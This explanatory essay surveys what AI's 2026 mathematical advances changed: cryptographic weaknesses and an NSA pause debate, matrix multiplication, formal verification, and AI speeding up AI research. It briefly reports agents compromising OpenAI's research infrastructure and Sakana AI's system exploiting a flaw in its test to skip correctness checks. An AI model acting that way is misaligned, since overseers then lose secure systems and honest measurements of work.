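Nobody outside a small group knows where in this range the new findings fall, or whether they concern P-256 at all. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked it.

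### What is at risk now

| Cryptography | Public evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AES | The published attack works only on weakened versions |
| RSA and elliptic curves | The likeliest places for the undisclosed weaknesses, but nobody has confirmed this |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | The companies say the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect them |
| HAWK | Much weaker than its designers intended, but not in use |

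Messages sent in the past are a separate problem. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for judging the risk. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, an organization needs y years to change its encryption, and a practical attack is z years away. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

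Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to switch encryption. If an attack arrives in 15 years, it will expose records that the hospital still has to protect, because those added just before the switch must stay secret until year 23. Switching in one year would only bring that date forward to year 21, but the hospital would stop adding exposed records two years sooner. Signatures are different, because forging one usually requires an attack that works while people still accept that kind of signature.

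Companies and software developers have already acted on the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years but now aim to finish by mid-2027. Hutchison reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and that Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, released a post-quantum way to set up connections. OpenSSH's developers changed the default key type in the next version of their program, which is used to control remote computers, to one that uses a larger elliptic curve.

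Soghoian worries that this speed could lead to a rushed upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and points out that important systems could fail during the change. Moving everyone to lattice-based encryption would also be a mistake if AI later found a practical attack on it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore treats the ability to replace an algorithm quickly as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

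### Should AI companies slow down this research?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*), the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, and by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and saying it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

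The NSA may also want lasting rules. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the proposals include security clearances for researchers and giving the NSA a first look at their findings.

The case for a pause is mainly about theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If the companies don't develop an attack, it can't leak from them, and people can start replacing their encryption without knowing the details of an attack.

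Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slower research. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If rivals can make the same discoveries independently, a pause gives them time to catch up and leaves defenders knowing less. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells products that depend on advanced cryptography, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting it, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

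A pause on research would help if rivals are most likely to get an attack by stealing it, but would do harm if they are most likely to discover one independently. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for independent discovery, although both have far more computing power than most potential attackers. The effect of a pause also depends on which research it stops. Once everyone has decided to abandon RSA and elliptic curves, better attacks on them do little to help defenders, whereas attacks on lattices show whether the replacement is safe. A pause on all cryptography research would stop both kinds of work.

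Soghoian raises a different concern about the NSA's role. The agency breaks foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could use early knowledge of a new weakness to attack systems as well as to fix them. The US government has a formal process for weighing secrecy against safety in such cases, but he thinks it is tilted towards secrecy. He would prefer that cryptographers be briefed and free to speak, and that NIST speak publicly for the government.

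### A faster way to multiply matrices

AI has also found a better algorithm for matrix multiplication, one of the most common calculations in computing. A matrix is a table of numbers, and programs multiply matrices to simulate structures, draw graphics and run neural networks. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices calculates n² entries with n multiplications each, or n³ multiplications in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

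Researchers had since brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected the true answer to be 2. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Here is what the exponents imply for n = 10,000 if we ignore everything else:

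| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

An exponent describes only how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. The number of operations is closer to C × n^2.25, where C is a constant that depends on the method. The new method's apparent speedups, 3 times over the previous best and 1,000 times over the school method, leave out this constant. If C were a million, the new method would be faster than the school method only for n above 100 million, where n^0.75 exceeds a million. Storing one matrix of that size would take about 80 million gigabytes.

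A million is only an example, but methods with exponents near 2.37 had constants so large that nobody used them. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms, because they would be faster only on inputs too large to occur on Earth. Real computers add further obstacles. Chips contain circuits designed for the school method, moving numbers in and out of memory can take longer than multiplying them, and some fast methods make rounding errors worse. Even Strassen's fairly simple method helps only with large matrices, and then by much less than one would expect from the table.

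The lower bound may be the more useful half of the result. With it, researchers can stop looking for a method with exponent 2, and it settles the exponent for related problems such as solving large systems of linear equations. The constant factor could still be improved, and most programmers would notice that.

AI can find practical algorithms when people ask for them directly. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, and that the rule recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule was a few lines of code, and nobody had to prove a theorem about it because AlphaEvolve could test candidates in a simulation of the data centres.

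### Why the famous theorems change so little

Meteorologists and aircraft engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day, but OpenAI's proof about them doesn't improve weather forecasts or aircraft. The Millennium problem asks whether a perfectly smooth flow must stay smooth forever or can develop an infinite speed somewhere, and neither answer changes the forecasting or design software. A real fluid can't reach an infinite speed, because it is made of molecules and the equations stop describing it at very small scales.

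Weather forecasts go wrong for reasons the proof doesn't address. Forecasters don't know the exact starting state of the atmosphere, and small errors grow. Their computers also divide the air into boxes several kilometres wide and have to approximate whatever happens inside each box, such as cloud formation. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction takes about 16 times as much computing, because there are eight times as many boxes and about twice as many time steps.

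Aircraft designers face a similar limit because the smallest swirls in turbulent air are tiny compared with a wing. A simulation that includes all the swirls needs about Re^(9/4) points by a standard estimate, where Re, the Reynolds number, measures how strongly the air's momentum outweighs its stickiness. (The exponent matches the one for matrices by coincidence.) For a Reynolds number of ten million, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ points, so engineers approximate the small swirls and test the results in wind tunnels. An idea from the proof might eventually lead to a better approximation, but someone would have to find and test it.

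The Riemann hypothesis is more directly connected to practical work, but it still changes almost nothing there. To make an RSA key, a computer has to find two large primes. One method, Miller's test, checks a number n against every whole number up to 2(ln n)². The test is never wrong if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge and Claude have now proved the version it needs. For a typical prime with 1,024 binary digits, the test takes about a million checks. Programmers normally do a few dozen random checks instead. With 40 of them, the chance of accepting any given composite number is below one in 10²⁴, which is already good enough. Nobody will switch to Miller's test just because the proof has removed the little doubt that remained about it.

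Mathematicians' assumptions are often this reliable, which is one reason proving them rarely surprises engineers. Anyone who needed the Riemann hypothesis for a calculation could assume it was true. A result is more likely to surprise engineers if it refutes an assumption people rely on, such as the assumption that some code is too hard to break. A counterexample or a fast algorithm is therefore more likely than a confirmation to change something outside mathematics quickly.

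### Physics, chemistry and biology

Hutchison ranks the sciences by how much they depend on the world outside mathematics. Physics depends on it least, because physicists can get a long way by calculation. Chemistry comes next, then biology. But even physicists have to wait for evidence. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and a detector first registered one in 2015. If AI produced a new physical theory tomorrow, testing it might take decades. So far, AI's best-known physics-related results in 2026 are theorems about equations physicists already had, and they contain no new predictions about nature.

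The clearest example from chemistry has little to do with proving theorems. In June, OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. The laboratory carried out 10,080 reactions to improve a difficult way of joining molecules. A chemist running ten reactions a day would need nearly three years to do the same, working every day. Most of the time saved comes from the robots. The model presumably contributed by deciding what to try, which depends more on knowledge of chemistry than on an ability to prove things.

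Biologists depend even more on experiments. Hutchison quotes Anthropic's head of life sciences as saying that the final test will remain "in real lab work" for a while, and Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded years before AI could do research mathematics. It was trained on structures that scientists had measured over decades, and its predictions were tested in a regular blind competition. AI can therefore transform part of a science without being good at mathematics, but it needs measurements that mathematical ability can't provide.

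### Proving that programs are correct

The skill behind AI's formal proofs may be more useful than the theorems. Programmers can use it to prove that software is correct (formal verification), which people have seldom attempted because it takes so much work. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Claude's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI could now do much of this work cheaply.

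Early examples from 2026 include the two verified checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Proof checkers are unusually good candidates for verification, though, because they have a short and exact specification, which is that they must never accept a false proof. For an operating system or a payment service, programmers have to specify much more, including how the processor behaves. There is not yet good public evidence that AI has made verification routine in ordinary software.

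Cryptography also shows the limits of such proofs. Google's Chrome browser has for years used elliptic-curve code with a machine-checked proof that it does the curve arithmetic correctly. The proof can't guarantee that an attacker won't recover k from Q, since nobody has proved that this is hard. If the rumours about P-256 are right, even code that has been proved correct will have to be replaced.

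### How Hilton's list compares

The table compares these effects with the fields that Jacob Hilton expected in 2025 that superhuman mathematics would change most. "Shown" means AI's mathematical work has had a documented effect, "plausible" means there is a clear way it could have one, and "absent" means there is little or no public sign of one.

| Field | On Hilton's list? | Effect so far | Main reason |
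|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | Shown | New attacks, and companies replacing encryption sooner |
| Theoretical computer science | Yes | Shown | The exponent of matrix multiplication |
| Formal verification of software | Yes | Plausible | AI writes long formal proofs quickly, but most software lacks a specification |
| Theoretical physics | Yes | Plausible | New theorems about known equations, but no new predictions |
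| Programming languages | Yes | Absent | Little public evidence either way |
| Everyday matrix calculations | No | Absent | Constant factors and existing chips |
| Chemistry and biology | No | Absent | AI helps, but mainly through data and experiments |
| Weather forecasts and aircraft | No | Absent | The limits are measurements and computing power |

Hilton wrote his list before any of these results, and it has held up well. Both fields with documented effects are on it, and the fields where people might have hoped for quick benefits, such as aircraft design, are not. But the list is fairly safe, since its fields are already close to mathematics, and a year is too short to judge the slower fields.

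Hilton also hoped that formal verification would make superhuman mathematics unusually helpful to defenders. So far, the largest effect has come from finding weaknesses. Defenders have gained from that too, because the companies that found the weaknesses reported them, but that benefit depended on who found them first. Verified software, by contrast, would protect people regardless of who had the best AI.

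## Could mathematical AI speed up AI research?

AI agents already seem to speed up AI research at some companies, but nobody has shown how much of this comes from their mathematical ability. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. The savings from individual algorithms that AI has found are easier to document, and most are small.

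Faster AI research would affect every other domain. It could make AI better at law or office work sooner, even if practice at mathematics never improved a model's legal reasoning.

### Which parts are mathematical or cheap to check

To improve a model, researchers need an idea, code to test it, and experiments that compare models with and without the idea. Someone then has to judge whether the difference is real and whether the idea is worth a larger trial on scarce computers.

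| Part of AI research | How mathematical is it? | How cheap is it to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost entirely | Cheap with a formal proof, but someone must test whether the assumptions fit real models |
| Algorithm design | Partly | Cheap if a short training run shows the benefit, expensive if only a large model does |
| Code | Slightly | Often cheap, because programs can run tests and measure speed |
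| Experiments | Slightly | Expensive, because training a large model can take months |
| Judgement | Hardly | Expensive, because a choice of project may take months to pay off |
| Compute | Not a skill | Companies have to buy it, though better algorithms make it go further |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the text written by the company's coding agents by type of research work. In January, most of it was code. By August, agents were doing more of every type of work, especially monitoring training runs and giving technical help. One team had stopped holding office hours because so few researchers came with problems. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the text, and people still set the priorities.

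### Hilton's exclusion and a reply

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton deliberately leaves out of his forecast the possibility that AI will rapidly improve AI. He explains that superhuman mathematics would surprise nobody if that were happening, and he wanted to show that it was plausible even without such help. He considered rapid AI-driven improvement a serious possibility on the same timescale, but others had already written a lot about it.

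One commenter argued that this exclusion might matter a lot. This was probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, since another commenter refers to "Ryan". The commenter considered an AI that is fast, cheap and far superhuman at anything easy to check, which includes more than mathematics, and thought it could probably do a lot of coding and some small research tasks. Those skills might then transfer to harder research. The commenter guessed that fully automating research engineering alone would make AI progress about three times as fast, but added that this would require some skills that are hard to check.

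Hilton expected AI to lag in most of the economy, but said that AI research "might be a different story" and left it for another discussion. The reply also accepted his main forecast. It agreed even more strongly with a weaker version, in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but can't yet fully automate AI research.

The two therefore disagree mainly about whether it is safe to ignore the feedback. To see why that matters, suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months, and the ones after that take 7.7 and 6.1. If each improvement instead takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows despite the help from AI.

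Even very fast researchers would have to wait for computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. It puts the figure at about eight times based on a model by the AI Futures Project, while Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40 times. If progress grows as a fixed power of working speed, people would have to work about 13, 27 or 350 times as fast to triple progress under these three estimates, respectively. The reply's threefold acceleration is plausible under the first estimate but very hard to reach under the last.

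Faster research on algorithms would also have a limited effect because part of AI progress comes from growth in computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms and improvements made after training each triple its effect. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 40 a year. If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of research while compute kept growing at the same rate, the yearly factor would be 4.5 × 3² × 3² ≈ 365. That is about 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. Doubling the overall pace would require both kinds of research to go 2.7 times as fast.

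Safety problems can also delay research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and better mathematical AI wouldn't have shortened that pause.

### What the companies have measured

| Company | Measure | Result | Main reason for caution |
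|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October | Researchers changed which tasks they delegated |
| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of an internal capability index | No significant speed-up by October | A senior executive later credited AI with a large part in recent gains |
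| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Claude supplied some of the ratings |
| Anthropic | Pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, estimated by METR | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR had no comparison group |

OpenAI's figures come from its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) is the source for the longer tasks and the warning about delegation. The odds of success grew by about 16% per month on the shorter tasks and 20% on the longer ones. On FrontierMath's main set they had grown by 30% per month, so agents seem to have improved more slowly at research than at hard mathematical exercises. The comparison is rough because researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement,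 or begun to delegate harder ones, which would hide some of it.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). This doesn't fit the idea that AI does best at whatever is easiest to check. A program can measure how fast such code runs and whether its output is right, but judging whether a training run is going well takes experience. The code may be harder to write for other reasons, such as having to work inside a large existing system.

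An agent with a 46% success rate saves time only if people can spot its failures quickly. If a task takes a person three hours and a failed attempt is worthless, the agent saves 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 hours of work on average. Delegating the task is therefore worthwhile only if giving instructions and checking the result take less time than that.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% could do as much as the full team, agents make each of them about 1.7 times as productive. However, in a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They used much weaker tools than today's, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on impressions.

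Google DeepMind published its finding in a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior company executive, had said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

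Both statements could be true. AI may have begun to help more after the October report, or its help may have been offset by improvements becoming harder to find, so that the overall pace stayed the same. The report is better evidence about the pace because it describes a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview.

The evidence for a large speed-up comes from Anthropic. From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the estimated 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

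The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026). Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning improves models most easily. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at such tasks, with a much smaller speedup at running a project.

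The acceleration seems to come from AI helping researchers rather than replacing them. According to Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's 26% figure is consistent with this, because Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work under supervision. Even if those tasks took people no time, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35 times unless AI also helped with the rest.

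People draw very different forecasts from these numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which puts AI research plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though his apparent reply to Hilton had predicted substantial acceleration from a much stronger AI.

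Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He found that the tasks that benchmark trends predicted AI would complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long as those it managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it managed at Google. This is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary research. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because agents that handle only short tasks can still speed up a company's work.

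None of these measurements isolates the effect of mathematical ability. The agents write code, read logs and repair faults, and they would speed up some research even if they couldn't prove a theorem. The results are better evidence for the reply's claim about work that is easy to check than for any claim about mathematics itself.

### Algorithms that made AI cheaper

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The new version ran 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the original training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, by as much as 32.5%.

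A 1% saving on a large training run is worth a lot of money but barely changes the pace of AI research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve's result would matter more if AI could produce many like it. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve reduced the time engineers needed for this kind of work from weeks to days.

A larger saving came from an older kind of AI. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) describes a Google program that repeatedly altered short pieces of code and kept those that trained small models best. It found Lion, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Lion moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, while the standard rule, Adam, takes steps of different sizes for different parameters. Lion needed up to five times less compute to train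 one kind of image model and up to 2.3 times less for an image generator. But on language models it did about as well as Adam or only somewhat better. A large saving on one kind of model may therefore add little to the research that matters most for general ability.

These algorithms were easy to test, but such tests can still give wrong results. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an AI had made some calculations on graphics chips run 10 to 100 times as fast. Users soon found that some of the gains weren't real. The AI had exploited a fault in the testing program that let its code avoid the check for correct answers.

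The theorem on matrix multiplication hasn't produced a documented saving, perhaps because its method is practical only for enormous matrices. Many other improvements may be secret. OpenAI researchers told interviewers that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 that they discussed. OpenAI gave no figure for the compute saved. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at having ideas.

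### A theory of deep learning

Engineers still develop neural networks largely by trial and error, because nobody has a complete theory of why these networks work so well. One of Hilton's commenters hoped that a superhuman mathematician could help develop such a theory, so that people could design networks from principles and find more efficient training rules.

Mathematical theory has already saved compute in AI research. The learning rate controls how far training moves a model's parameters at each step. Trying many learning rates on a large model takes too much compute, and the best one for a small model often doesn't suit a larger one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to scale up models while keeping the best settings, including the learning rate, nearly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, then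 used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training it once. An AI that was good at mathematics might extend this theory.

Explaining why networks do well on new examples is harder. A classical theorem considers a model that training picks from N possible ones, using n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples satisfies

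new error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a network has 10 million parameters of 32 bits each and learns from a million images. There are 2^320,000,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 222 million and the square root is about 10.5. The theorem guarantees that the error rate is at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error. This is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

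A better proof based only on the network's size wouldn't fix this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on images with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, though random labels can't help classify new images. The same networks do well on new images when trained with correct labels, so a useful theory has to include something about real images or how networks learn from them.

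An AI could work out what follows from an assumption about images, but someone has to measure whether real images satisfy it. This makes the theory of deep learning more like physics than number theory. A mathematical AI would help most where researchers could test its assumptions on small models in a few hours, and least with behaviour that appears only in the largest models, where each test is expensive.

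### Mathematics for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and some of it is highly mathematical. Hilton, who does this kind of research, wrote in 2025 that AI was already helping him. He expected a superhuman AI mathematician to speed up the research significantly, although "philosophical hurdles" might remain.

For example, the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton worked when he wrote the essay, wants to explain how neural networks behave, partly to notice when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman turned part of this aim into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 0s and 1s without losing information.

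A circuit that scrambles 30 binary digits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. A random circuit turns roughly one in 1,024 of these into an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of having none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has none, its structure almost certainly explains why. According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has a fairly short explanation that a program can check quickly, and the same program would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

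A mathematical AI could settle a question like this, but an answer wouldn't make any AI safe. People would still have to show that neural networks resemble these circuits closely enough, and that the explanations would reveal dangerous behaviour. Bob made the same objection in the Arbital dialogue when he said that most of his research was working out which theorems to prove.

A mathematical AI could also help with part of AI safety research. Researchers often propose a definition of safe behaviour, then discover much later that some harmful system satisfies it. An AI that was good at finding counterexamples might find that system in an afternoon, which would let researchers test many more definitions. They would still have to judge whether a definition with no known counterexample captured what they cared about.

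OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher would also do alignment research, but warns against assuming that safety will keep pace with ability. One reason for concern is that benchmarks often capture gains in ability, while it is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well when nobody could check its work. If AI speeds up research most where results are easy to check, it could make models more capable faster than it makes them safer. Hilton gave more weight to the possibility that mathematical AI might help with alignment theory. This was one reason he considered work on superhuman mathematics "mildly preferable" to work on other AI abilities, though he wouldn't have made it the first choice for most people with the right skills.
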